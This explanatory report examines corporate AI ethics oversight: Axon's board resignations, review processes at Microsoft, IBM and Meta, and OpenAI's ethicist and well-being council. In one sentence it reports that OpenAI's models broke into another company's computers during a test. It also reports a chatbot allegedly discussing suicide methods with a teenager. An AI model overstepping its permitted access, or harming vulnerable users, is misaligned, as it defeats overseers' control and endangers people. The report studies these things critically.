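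The new plan differed greatly from the pilot. Drones would wait in school ceilings, and a remote operator would use the school's cameras to guide one to the attacker. Fortune (2022) reported that Smith told Reddit users each drone might carry up to four Taser darts and a loudspeaker, and could ram the attacker if the darts failed. He imagined 50 to 100 drones in a school. The board had briefly mentioned school shootings in its discussions, but Axon had never asked it to evaluate using drones to stop them, and the board had proposed no safeguards for that use.

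Smith mainly wanted a better response to mass shooters than another person with a gun, which he saw as the only workable option at the time. He said he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police in Uvalde, who had waited more than an hour before confronting the gunman. The idea predated that shooting, though. He had described a similar device in a 2019 book, and he compared the drones to fire sprinklers. He also thought the public should be discussing the idea, and later said the announcement was meant to "initiate a conversation".

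Axon estimated that police could probably have used a Taser drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked about it for *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Even if the figure is right, it supports the kind of police drone that the board had studied and does not show that a drone could stop an attack in a school.

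The school plan faced strong practical objections. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can stop a Taser from working, and they can close doors. Axon suggested cutting openings in doors for the drones. Friedman called the idea "crackpot", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The board had also warned Axon for years against constant surveillance, which the plan would have brought into schools.

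Axon had also promised to let the board discuss the pros and cons of risky technologies while the company was considering them. That promise applied even if, as Smith could argue, he had announced an idea and launched no product. Axon did not keep it when it gave the board two days to comment on an announcement the company was determined to make.

### The resignations and the pause

Nine members published their resignations on Monday, June 6. They included Friedman, the computer scientist Wael Abd-Almageed, the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

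Accounts differ on how many board members stayed. The figure of 11 members comes from the 2019 report and was out of date when the nine resigned. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) describes a 13-member board. WIRED counted four members who did not sign, which gives the same total. Friedman and colleagues later wrote that nine of 12 had resigned, which matches the 12 votes on the pilot. A 13th member who did not vote would explain the difference, but no account mentions one. The safest conclusion is that 12 people voted and either three or four stayed.

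The board members who stayed included former police chiefs of Seattle and Los Angeles and a former head of the California Highway Patrol. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, resigned even though she had voted for the pilot, so the split was not simply between supporters and opponents of armed drones. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not fully thought through.

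Axon paused the project at almost the same time. Some news reports date the pause to June 6, but WIRED and Friedman and colleagues date it to Sunday, June 5, the day before the nine published their statement. Smith evidently already knew they were leaving, because he wrote in his announcement of the pause that it was "unfortunate" that some members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions.

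The resignations were probably an important reason for the pause. The board's eight-to-four vote had not stopped Smith from announcing a more ambitious version of the drone within three weeks, but he suspended it within days of the resignations. Investors had given him no reason to retreat, since Axon's share price rose after the announcement. Other people had also attacked the plan, so it is impossible to say how much of the pressure came from the board.

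### What publicity could do

Unusually, the members who resigned could publicly cite a recorded vote and a promise that Axon itself had published, neither of which the members of Google's council had. Because Smith had announced the drone, the Axon members' secrecy agreements no longer stopped them from discussing it. If Axon had ignored the vote and developed the drone quietly, they could have resigned but might not have been free to explain why until it went on sale.

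They used this freedom again in January 2023, when they published a report explaining why they had rejected the pilot. It came out in the same week as an Axon conference where Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies. The report gave legislators and other manufacturers a detailed set of safeguards to consult, which might never have appeared if the members had resigned and said nothing more.

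Resigning also had a cost. The members could use this kind of pressure only once, and afterwards they no longer saw Axon's unreleased products. The company disbanded what remained of the board and in September 2022 introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which also replaced the Community Advisory Coalition. The Markup described it a year later:

| | AI Ethics Board | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council |
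|---|---|---|
| Led by | An outside law professor | An Axon executive vice-president |
| Scope | New AI and police technology with substantial ethical risks | "A limited number of products per year" |
| Operating principles | Published | None on Axon's website |
| Reports | Three published | None on Axon's website |

Axon said the new council was independent, but would not make its members available for interviews. The company's website no longer appeared to include the old board's reports or other references to it. The council lacked the features that had made the resignations effective. Axon may have had other reasons for the change, such as wanting more advice from community leaders, but those would not explain why it stopped publishing reports.

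The pause did not end the project either. In April 2023 Axon said it saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder, proposed a vote on ending the development of Taser drones. As of September 2023 Axon still had no Taser drone for sale and said the work was at an early stage. The lack of a product is weak evidence of restraint, because Smith had said from the start that the drone might be years away.

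Former members drew different lessons. Abd-Almageed told WIRED that companies should have to obey their ethics boards. A binding vote would have stopped the police pilot, but it would have stopped the school plan only if Axon had needed approval to announce or develop a product, not just to sell it. Calo was less troubled that Axon rejected the board's advice than that it abandoned the process before the board could explain its objections. He thought ethics needed law "to be a backstop". His position is more convincing because a company can dissolve any board it creates, and a binding vote at Axon would not have applied to its competitors.

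### Face recognition in Edmonton

The board's most important success, keeping face recognition off Axon's body cameras, has also weakened. Smith ruled the technology out for the time being in 2019, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on Axon cameras. About 50 officers took part, Sentinel Colorado reported. The software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had marked as potentially violent, armed, likely to escape or otherwise high-risk, and for another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant. The board had discussed a much shorter list of wanted people in 2019.

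The trial had some safeguards. It ran only in daylight, and the software was supposed to check faces only when officers were responding to a call or had started an investigation. Trained staff reviewed matches later at the station, so officers did not learn of them while on duty. This dealt with the board's concern that a false match might lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous. But this review process applied only to the trial, and police said the cameras might later warn officers of dangerous people nearby.

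Smith described the trial as "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said face recognition had become much more accurate since 2019, and tests outside the United States would show what safeguards it needed. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still make the software less accurate for people with darker skin. Smith's defence has some force, because laboratory tests cannot show how a camera will perform on a moving officer in an Edmonton winter.

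Friedman accepted that a pilot could be a good idea but wanted Axon to publish its evaluations first. He had seen too little evidence that the technology had overcome the faults his board found. He also objected that local legislators had not debated it. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said.

Edmonton's preparations only partly address his concerns. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on December 2, the day Axon and the police announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that her office warned it had not approved the trial, and that the police replied they needed only to submit the assessment. Kate Robertson,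 a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argued that the trial had no legal basis, but the police commission's chair disputed this. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), she called it probably the riskiest such surveillance programme she had observed in Canada.

The results of the trial, which used software from Corsight AI, were still unknown in April 2026. A fault had prevented matching for a week, and the police had asked for three more weeks in January, though it was unclear whether they got them. The police still had to report on the trial before taking any further action, so outsiders could not yet judge whether the system met the board's standard of equal accuracy for all groups.

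In 2019 the board noted that batteries were too weak for a camera to scan faces throughout an officer's shift. Axon (2026) announced a new camera in October with longer battery life and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Smith presented it as a way for officers to capture licences and documents without stopping what they were doing, but it is also likely to make constant face scanning more practical.

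It is unclear whether Axon consulted its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council about Edmonton. Smith defended the company publicly, as did Ann-Li Cooke, its director of responsible AI, who said the watch list was limited to people with serious offences. The board's objections to face recognition in 2019 and Axon's reply were both public, but any objections the council raised in 2025 were private.

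## Review run by management at Microsoft, IBM and Meta

Microsoft, IBM and Meta have relied mainly on their own employees to judge whether an AI product is safe and fair enough to release. As part of ordinary management, a product team describes its project, specialists look for possible harms, and a manager or committee can delay the project until the team has dealt with any they find. Unlike Axon's outside board, these reviewers do not need an invitation to see a product. But they answer to executives who want to release it, and the company decides how much to tell the public about their work.

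### Microsoft's committee, office and chief responsible AI officer

Microsoft began with the Aether committee, which it set up in 2017 with researchers, engineers and policy experts. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, the committee advises on the state of the technology, and its work led to the company's AI principles in 2018. Aether has also studied individual products. In a 2022 talk, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, described its study of Copilot, which writes computer code. The committee found that Copilot could introduce security flaws, leak information and help attackers produce malicious software in bulk, and that programmers might trust it too much. The study led to more than 30 requests for changes, and Microsoft added safety features and closer monitoring.

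In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI to turn such advice into rules. The office coordinated the writing of the Responsible AI Standard, which sets out what engineers must do to uphold each principle. Its head, Natasha Crampton, is the chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft's equivalent of an AI ethics officer. Product groups have "champions", employees who look out for problems in their own group and help colleagues follow the Standard.

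Crampton's programme has good access to the top of the company. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes quarterly meetings with a Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The other members are corporate vice-presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. The programme's leaders also regularly meet a committee of the board of directors. Together, these people could stop any product, but many of the council's members are also responsible for building or selling the company's products.

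### How a health product went through review

Microsoft's most demanding procedure is for "sensitive uses". Employees must report a project if someone could foresee its use or misuse doing any of the following:

- seriously affecting a person's legal status or opportunities in life
- causing significant physical or psychological injury
- restricting a person's human rights

Microsoft's example of the first is a system that decides who gets priority for health care, which would cover the hospital algorithm that ranked Black patients too low.

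After a report, the Sensitive Uses team in Crampton's office reviews the project with its developers and their champion, using the developers' impact assessment. It may consult specialists elsewhere in the company. A panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights advises on cases that are new or especially serious. The team then sets requirements that the developers must meet before the project can go ahead, although nobody outside Microsoft could enforce them.

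Copilot Health went through this procedure before its release in May 2026. The chatbot answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from devices such as smartwatches. The developers and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks, that the chatbot might rely on poor sources and that it might answer before it had enough information. For example, a user who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot.

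To reduce the first risk, the developers used a published method for rating health sources and added material from Harvard Health on more than 500 common conditions and treatments. To reduce the second, they designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians and some members of the public tried the chatbot. Microsoft then released it only to selected adults in the United States, because its user research had involved similar people.

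These are sensible changes, and the reviewers were involved early enough to influence the design. However, Microsoft's account gives no error rates for the finished product. It also doesn't mention any disagreement, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers asked for more than they got.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019. It had handled almost 150 in the eleven months to May 2023, so the yearly number has roughly tripled. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or similar software that acts with some independence, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. In the same twelve months, Microsoft also did a more general review of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

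The figures measure how much work the reviewers do but not how strict they are, because Microsoft does not say how many sensitive uses it refused or how many it approved unchanged.

### What Microsoft refused and limited

In the best documented refusal, Microsoft turned down a California police force that wanted face recognition in its cars and on its body cameras. Officers planned to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Brad Smith, who announced the refusal in April 2019, said the software had learned mainly from pictures of white men, so officers would have held innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government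 contracts* adds that the company also declined a deal with a country considered not free.

In 2023 Microsoft credited the police decision to its Sensitive Uses review. It called the police force's plan premature and said society needed to debate the technology and pass laws on it first.

Axon's ethics board gave the company similar advice two months after Smith's announcement. Microsoft's reviewers had more direct power because their review ended in a refusal, while Axon could have ignored its board. But Axon's board published its reasoning at length, whereas the public knows about Microsoft's decision because Smith chose to mention it at a Stanford conference.

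More often, the review ends with limits on a product. Custom Neural Voice can imitate a person's voice almost perfectly, which is useful to someone about to lose their voice through illness and to a fraudster. Microsoft (2022) restricted it to approved customers and uses, and added technical checks to make sure the speaker was taking part. It announced similar limits for face recognition.

At the same time, Microsoft said it would retire features that guessed people's emotions, sex or age from their faces. Experts had told the company that scientists did not agree on how to define emotions, and that the guesses might not hold across regions and groups of people. *Gender Shades* had tested the sex-labelling feature in 2017. Microsoft therefore took five years to give up a feature with a known and serious fault, although it may have improved the feature's accuracy in the meantime.

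Microsoft's own testing has also missed important problems. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech recognition programs across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. Microsoft admitted that its tests had not covered enough kinds of speech, and hired a sociolinguist to help fix this. In February 2023 it released a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot, after months of testing the underlying model. It discovered only after the release that very long conversations could produce replies "inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone". That wording understated the problem, since the chatbot had told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

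### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

Product designers did not always know how to apply the rules from Crampton's office. A separate team, Ethics and Society, helped them and wrote rules where none existed. In 2020 it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft cut it to about seven people in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 employees, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

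Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the first cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, told the team that Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm the company's products had done to society. He declined, but said that the team was "evolving" and that product teams would do more of the work. Five months later, the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

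Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its principles into practice, in product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023 it counted nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, more than a third of them full-time. Ethics review at Microsoft therefore continued after the closure, but the company lost a group that had time to think about a product's wider effects while others were hurrying to finish it.

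In its last major project, in 2022, the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy an artist's style so well that people could hardly tell the result from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace to sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft had done neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made changes other than the two the team suggested.

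Scott's position is a weakness in this arrangement because he helps lead the council that oversees responsible AI and was also one of the two executives pressing for speed. A reviewer who wants to delay a product built on OpenAI's models may have to convince an executive who wants it released quickly.

### An Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's cloud

Review before release can address only the uses that employees foresee. A customer who rents storage and computing power from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can use them for something nobody at Microsoft had considered.

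In early 2025, employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of Azure and Microsoft's AI in Gaza. Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to help. After interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. On August 6 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit this use, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

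On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the services it provided to the ministry.

Privacy is part of the reason Microsoft did not find this sooner. It does not read customers' files in such investigations, and Smith acknowledged that the *Guardian*'s sources had information the company could not obtain. But the evidence Smith cited came from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. The earlier review had also looked at company documents, so privacy cannot fully explain why it found nothing. The reviewers may not have known what to look for before the *Guardian*'s more precise allegations. In *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights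 Abuses* (2025), Human Rights Watch welcomed the cut-off as a first step but argued that Microsoft had had ample reason to check more closely.

Neither of Microsoft's 2025 statements mentions a Sensitive Uses review of the ministry's account. Plain data storage is not an AI product, so an order for more of it might not have triggered a review.

The cut-off may also have come too late to matter to the military. The unit, known as Unit 8200, seems to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian*'s report, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Military officials said in Israeli news reports cited by Lawfare that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data. The officials had an interest in playing down the damage, but their account fits the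 reported move.

Outsiders still know little about what Microsoft stopped providing. In *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, Access Now complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which it still provided. In May 2026, Access Now, Amnesty International and three other groups asked Microsoft to publish its findings, according to the digital rights group EFF.

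In June 2026, Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry and tighter human rights controls for work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* lists stricter checks before such contracts, periodic reviews of whether customers are following the rules, and new ways for employees to raise concerns, including anonymously. The periodic reviews fill the most obvious gap, because a check at the time of sale cannot account for a war that starts two years later. Reviewers will still have to work without opening customers' files, so anonymous reports from employees may be more useful.

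### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM gives more authority to a single committee. Francesca Rossi, who later argued that companies should appoint chief AI ethics officers, joined IBM in 2015. She then gathered 40 colleagues to work on AI ethics, which eventually led to an internal board, according to Fortune (2021). In 2024 IBM named her as co-chair with Christina Montgomery. Montgomery was the chief privacy and trust officer and had earlier been secretary to IBM's board of directors, according to Tapestry Networks' *Christina Montgomery*. IBM now calls the committee its Responsible Technology Board, another example of the move away from the word "ethics".

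One committee could not inspect the work of more than 345,000 IBM employees in over 175 countries, according to Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI*. Each business unit therefore has "focal points", employees officially responsible for finding ethical problems and dealing with them or passing them on.

The invented hiring program can illustrate this procedure, which IBM describes in general terms. The team proposing the program would first take it to the focal point in its business unit. IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* lists some of the questions that would follow: who will use the program, whether it could violate anyone's rights, whether it will handle data lawfully, whether it is fair, and whether the company can explain its results. The focal point would also look up similar projects that the board had reviewed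 and check the program against a list of uses that need the board's approval. If the risk were small, the focal point could settle the matter with the team. A program that ranks job applicants would probably go to the board.

The board can evidently refuse a project, because requiring its approval would otherwise be meaningless. IBM also says the board makes decisions about products, services, policies and research. But a Policy Advisory Committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board, helps set the level of risk the company will accept, and could presumably overrule the board. IBM has explained the procedure in much more detail than the results, so it is hard to know how often the board refuses a project, or what happens when a large contract depends on its approval.

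It is also unclear what part IBM's ethics board played in the company's best-known ethical decision. On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote to Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. He said the company opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The board was an obvious place to discuss the withdrawal, and Rossi and Montgomery were well qualified to advise on it. But Krishna's letter did not mention the board, so it does not show whether the board proposed the decision, approved it or simply heard about it.

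The withdrawal also cost IBM fairly little, because face recognition brought in little revenue, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by CNBC at the time. The term "general-purpose" left room for exceptions. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates revealed that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometric system for the British government, with a face-matching function for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system would not be used for mass surveillance. The defence is reasonable, since comparing one photograph with a database is different from scanning a crowd, but it would be more convincing if IBM had published the board's view of the contract.

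### Meta's dispersed team and automated reviews

Meta's Oversight Board rules on individual Facebook and Instagram posts but does not approve new products. A Responsible AI team created in 2019 did part of the work of making Meta's AI fairer and safer until late 2023, by which time layoffs had shrunk it. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other parts of the company before it could act on its ideas.

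In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to the AI infrastructure group. Meta said it would continue to invest in responsible AI, that the staff would keep supporting this work across the company, and that the new arrangement would make it easier to expand.

Montgomery gave much the same explanation at Microsoft, and it has some merit. A specialist who works beside the engineers hears about a problem sooner and can help fix it, as members of Google's Ethical AI team did with Gmail. But after such a move, the specialist usually reports to someone with a product to launch, and nobody is left whose main job is to compare products across the company or take unwelcome findings to senior executives.

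Until 2025, risk specialists at Meta reviewed new features and changes to its apps, and had to approve them before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

Under the new procedure, a team that wants to change, for example, how Instagram recommends videos fills in a questionnaire about the project. An AI system usually gives an immediate decision, with a list of risks and the requirements to meet before launch. The team itself confirms that it has met them. A human reviews the project if it raises new kinds of risk or the team asks for a human reviewer.

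Meta told NPR that it wanted to simplify decisions. It said it was automating only low-risk ones and auditing the results, and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But according to documents NPR saw, Meta was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

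Meta's reasons for automating review have some merit. The company makes many small changes, and a reviewer who has to check the colour of a button has less time for a feature that lets strangers contact children. Software also applies the same rule every time. Microsoft has automated part of its own procedure. Employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software selects the requirements that apply, but human reviewers still assess sensitive uses.

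The danger is that a risky product will be classed as low-risk, because the classification depends on answers from people who want to launch the product and may not recognise its faults. The designers of the hospital algorithm, for example, could have answered every routine question truthfully without noticing its bias. An audit might find such a mistake only after the software had been in use for months.

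Unlike most companies, Meta is required by a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product, keep records, and let an independent assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. It cannot abolish those reviews, although it can automate much of the work. The settlement does not cover questions such as whether a recommendation system harms teenagers' mental health.

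### Early access and private decisions

Internal reviewers can check more products, and work more closely with developers, than any of the outside boards in the earlier cases could. With only a few meetings a year, Google's council and Axon's board could not have examined more than 450 sensitive uses in twelve months, or worked with the developers of a health chatbot during its design. A company that wants all its risky products checked will need employees to do most of the checking.

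It is less clear whether these employees can stop a product that matters greatly to the company. The companies could afford the known refusals. Microsoft gave up a contract with one police force, and IBM left a business that reportedly earned it little. OpenAI's models were a harder test for Microsoft in 2022 and 2023, because executives saw a chance to overtake Google. Microsoft tested the models and added safeguards, but it also shrank and then closed a team studying their risks.

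A formal role in the release procedure seems to give reviewers some protection. Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which must approve sensitive projects, and closed the team that mainly advised designers. But managers can change the procedure unless a law or a settlement prevents them. Meta's risk reviewers also had a compulsory role, and the company still handed most of their decisions to software.

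Companies could let outsiders check more of this work without revealing trade secrets. They could publish how many projects their reviewers refused, delayed or changed, and how often a senior executive overruled them. An independent auditor could also read a random sample of the files, such as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses files, to find out what the reviewers had asked for and whether they got it. Microsoft already has some experience of sharing sensitive information, because it lets outside firms and government institutes in the United States and Britain test its AI models.

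## OpenAI's head of ethics and its council on well-being

OpenAI reportedly had only one dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar. She joined in August 2025 and left in late July 2026. The company also employs many safety researchers, but they mostly try to stop models from causing harm, and somebody also has to ask whether the company should offer a product at all. OpenAI faced that question in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults. The company had introduced a council of eight outside advisers on well-being the same day, all of whom reportedly opposed the plan.

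### Bakalar's job

Bakalar has a doctorate in political science and wrote her dissertation on speech in democratic life, according to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026). She held academic posts at Princeton, Temple University and University College London. She then spent six years at Meta, where she led the AI ethics programmes and applied their principles to Facebook and Instagram. She was Meta's chief ethicist when the company broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023.

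The Financial Times made her departure public on August 10, 2026, in *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she had mainly worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate about whether machines could be conscious. The same person described her as the company's only dedicated ethicist. The published accounts do not specify whom she reported to, mention any staff of her own, or indicate whether she could delay a release, so her title alone is a poor guide to her influence.

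OpenAI did not announce that she had left. She declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, and neither she nor the company has given a reason. Her silence is not evidence of a dispute, since people often say nothing when they change jobs, whether or not they have an exit agreement.

Some reports grouped Bakalar's departure with others, including Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which counted it among a "spate of departures" from the safety and alignment teams. But according to *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026), the known reasons for two of the others have little in common. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July during a reorganisation that brought safety and research teams closer together. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, left after nearly nine years at OpenAI and said he had no single reason. Neither account establishes why Bakalar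 left.

In August 2026 OpenAI had not replaced her. Ramesh wrote that the company had no plans to replace her directly, but cited the *Financial Times*, which reported only that there was no replacement. The difference matters because OpenAI could be slow to fill the post and still think it was needed, whereas a decision not to replace her would change how the company handles ethics.

### One owner or many

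OpenAI's reply to the *Financial Times* suggested that it did not see the empty post as a problem. "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI," a spokesperson said, adding that several research teams considered ethics as they built models. While she still had the job, Bakalar had similarly told an AI conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no AI company should have a single employee as its "moral centre".

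There are good reasons to spread the work. More than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week in early 2026, and one ethicist could not have examined every change to it. Engineers also make many ethical decisions while making technical ones, as the designers of the hospital algorithm did, and an ethicist in another department may hear of them too late. Employees who can leave ethics to a specialist may also stop thinking about it, which is Sweidan's worry about chief ethics officers. And a company that relies on one person for ethical judgement loses that judgement when the person resigns.

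The main objection is that nobody then has to answer for the result. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to sound more affectionate because users come back to it more often. The researchers and the product managers may each assume that the other group has considered whether lonely people will come to depend on it, and the lawyers may check only whether the chatbot is legal. Even if all of them are conscientious, the question could go unasked. If the company had an ethics officer, a director could ask her whether she had reviewed the chatbot and what she had advised, and an engineer with doubts would know whom to tell.

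A dedicated officer also has time to consider ethics. Researchers who do this alongside their other work have deadlines, and their managers will probably judge them by whether the model is ready.

The two arguments are compatible, because a company can involve many teams in ethics and still put one person in charge. Bakalar warned against relying on a single person, but in the same remarks she said her own job was to lead the work. Microsoft has both champions in its product groups and a chief responsible AI officer. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for safety. Many of its teams work on it, and a Safety and Security Committee chaired by Zico Kolter oversees practices across the company on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it. OpenAI's reply is therefore a good argument for involving research teams in ethics but a weak one for having nobody in charge of it.

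The spokesperson also mentioned new systems to prevent models from misbehaving. These were relevant because OpenAI's models had recently broken into another company's computers during a test. But such systems cannot settle questions like whether a chatbot should have sexual conversations with users.

OpenAI had earlier disbanded its mission alignment team, which it created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company moved the team's seven members to other groups and made Achiam, who had led the team, chief futurist. As with Meta's Responsible AI team, outsiders can't easily tell how much of their old work the members continued in their new jobs.

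### The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI began informally consulting specialists in mental health and child development in 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself that April, which gave the company an urgent reason to seek advice. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

On October 14 the company named eight advisers in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025):

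| Member | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a non-profit organisation | Neuroscience, child development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Computing and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College and Arcade Therapeutics | Psychology, digital games for mental health |
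| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Psychiatry, digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology for treating depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Psychology of video games and social media |
| Robert Ross | Formerly The California Endowment, a health foundation | Paediatrics, public health |

The council was much more specialised than Google's 2019 council. All eight members knew about health, psychology or the effects of technology on people, and none was there for political balance. But the council had no specialist in suicide prevention. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) called this omission striking after the lawsuit, crediting the point to Ars Technica.

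OpenAI also consulted a Global Physician Network of more than 250 doctors, some of them psychiatrists, on subjects including crisis intervention, so it could argue that it had this expertise outside the council. But the doctors in the network were specialists OpenAI could call on, and they would not have taken part in the council's discussions.

OpenAI was open about the council's lack of power. In September it said that the council would advise on "product, research, and policy decisions" but that OpenAI would remain accountable for its choices (OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025)). In its October announcement, the company promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and repeated that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not promise there that the council would have a vote, a budget, a right to see products before release or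 reports of its own.

Within those limits the members had some influence. Before parental controls launched, several members helped OpenAI decide which ones to build first and how to alert parents when a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their comments changed the tone of the alerts. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) credited the council with helping on a planned feature that would let an adult choose a trusted person for ChatGPT to notify if the user may need support. In both cases OpenAI already wanted to build the feature and needed help to do it well. The plan for erotica, which people came to call adult mode, tested whether the council could also persuade the company not to build something.

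### Altman's promise

In May 2024, before the council existed, OpenAI published a document on how its models should behave, which said the company was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual and other explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write it, told NPR that the company wanted to start a conversation about whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images. She said sexual deepfakes of real people were "out of the question" (Michigan Public, 2024).

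Altman turned this possibility into a promise on October 14, 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its council. In a post on X quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. The company would now relax the rules, and a change planned for December would allow "erotica for verified adults", a phrase quoted by Futurism.

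The businessman Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, were among those who objected. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the age limit to the one on R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025). He said the company would still forbid content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

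He had a reasonable point about freedom. Adults may legally read erotic fiction, and a company that forbids the subject to hundreds of millions of users exercises a good deal of control over their private lives. But the comparison with films addresses only the risk to children. A chatbot, unlike a film, can answer users, remember previous conversations and seem to return their affection, and an adult may come to depend on it.

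Altman did not warn his employees about the post, according to later *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. He therefore probably did not consult the council, which had first met as a group only a week earlier. Some employees were frustrated that he made the announcement on the day the company presented its new advisers.

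### The warning in January 2026

OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode in January, and according to the *Journal*, all eight members objected. They argued that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

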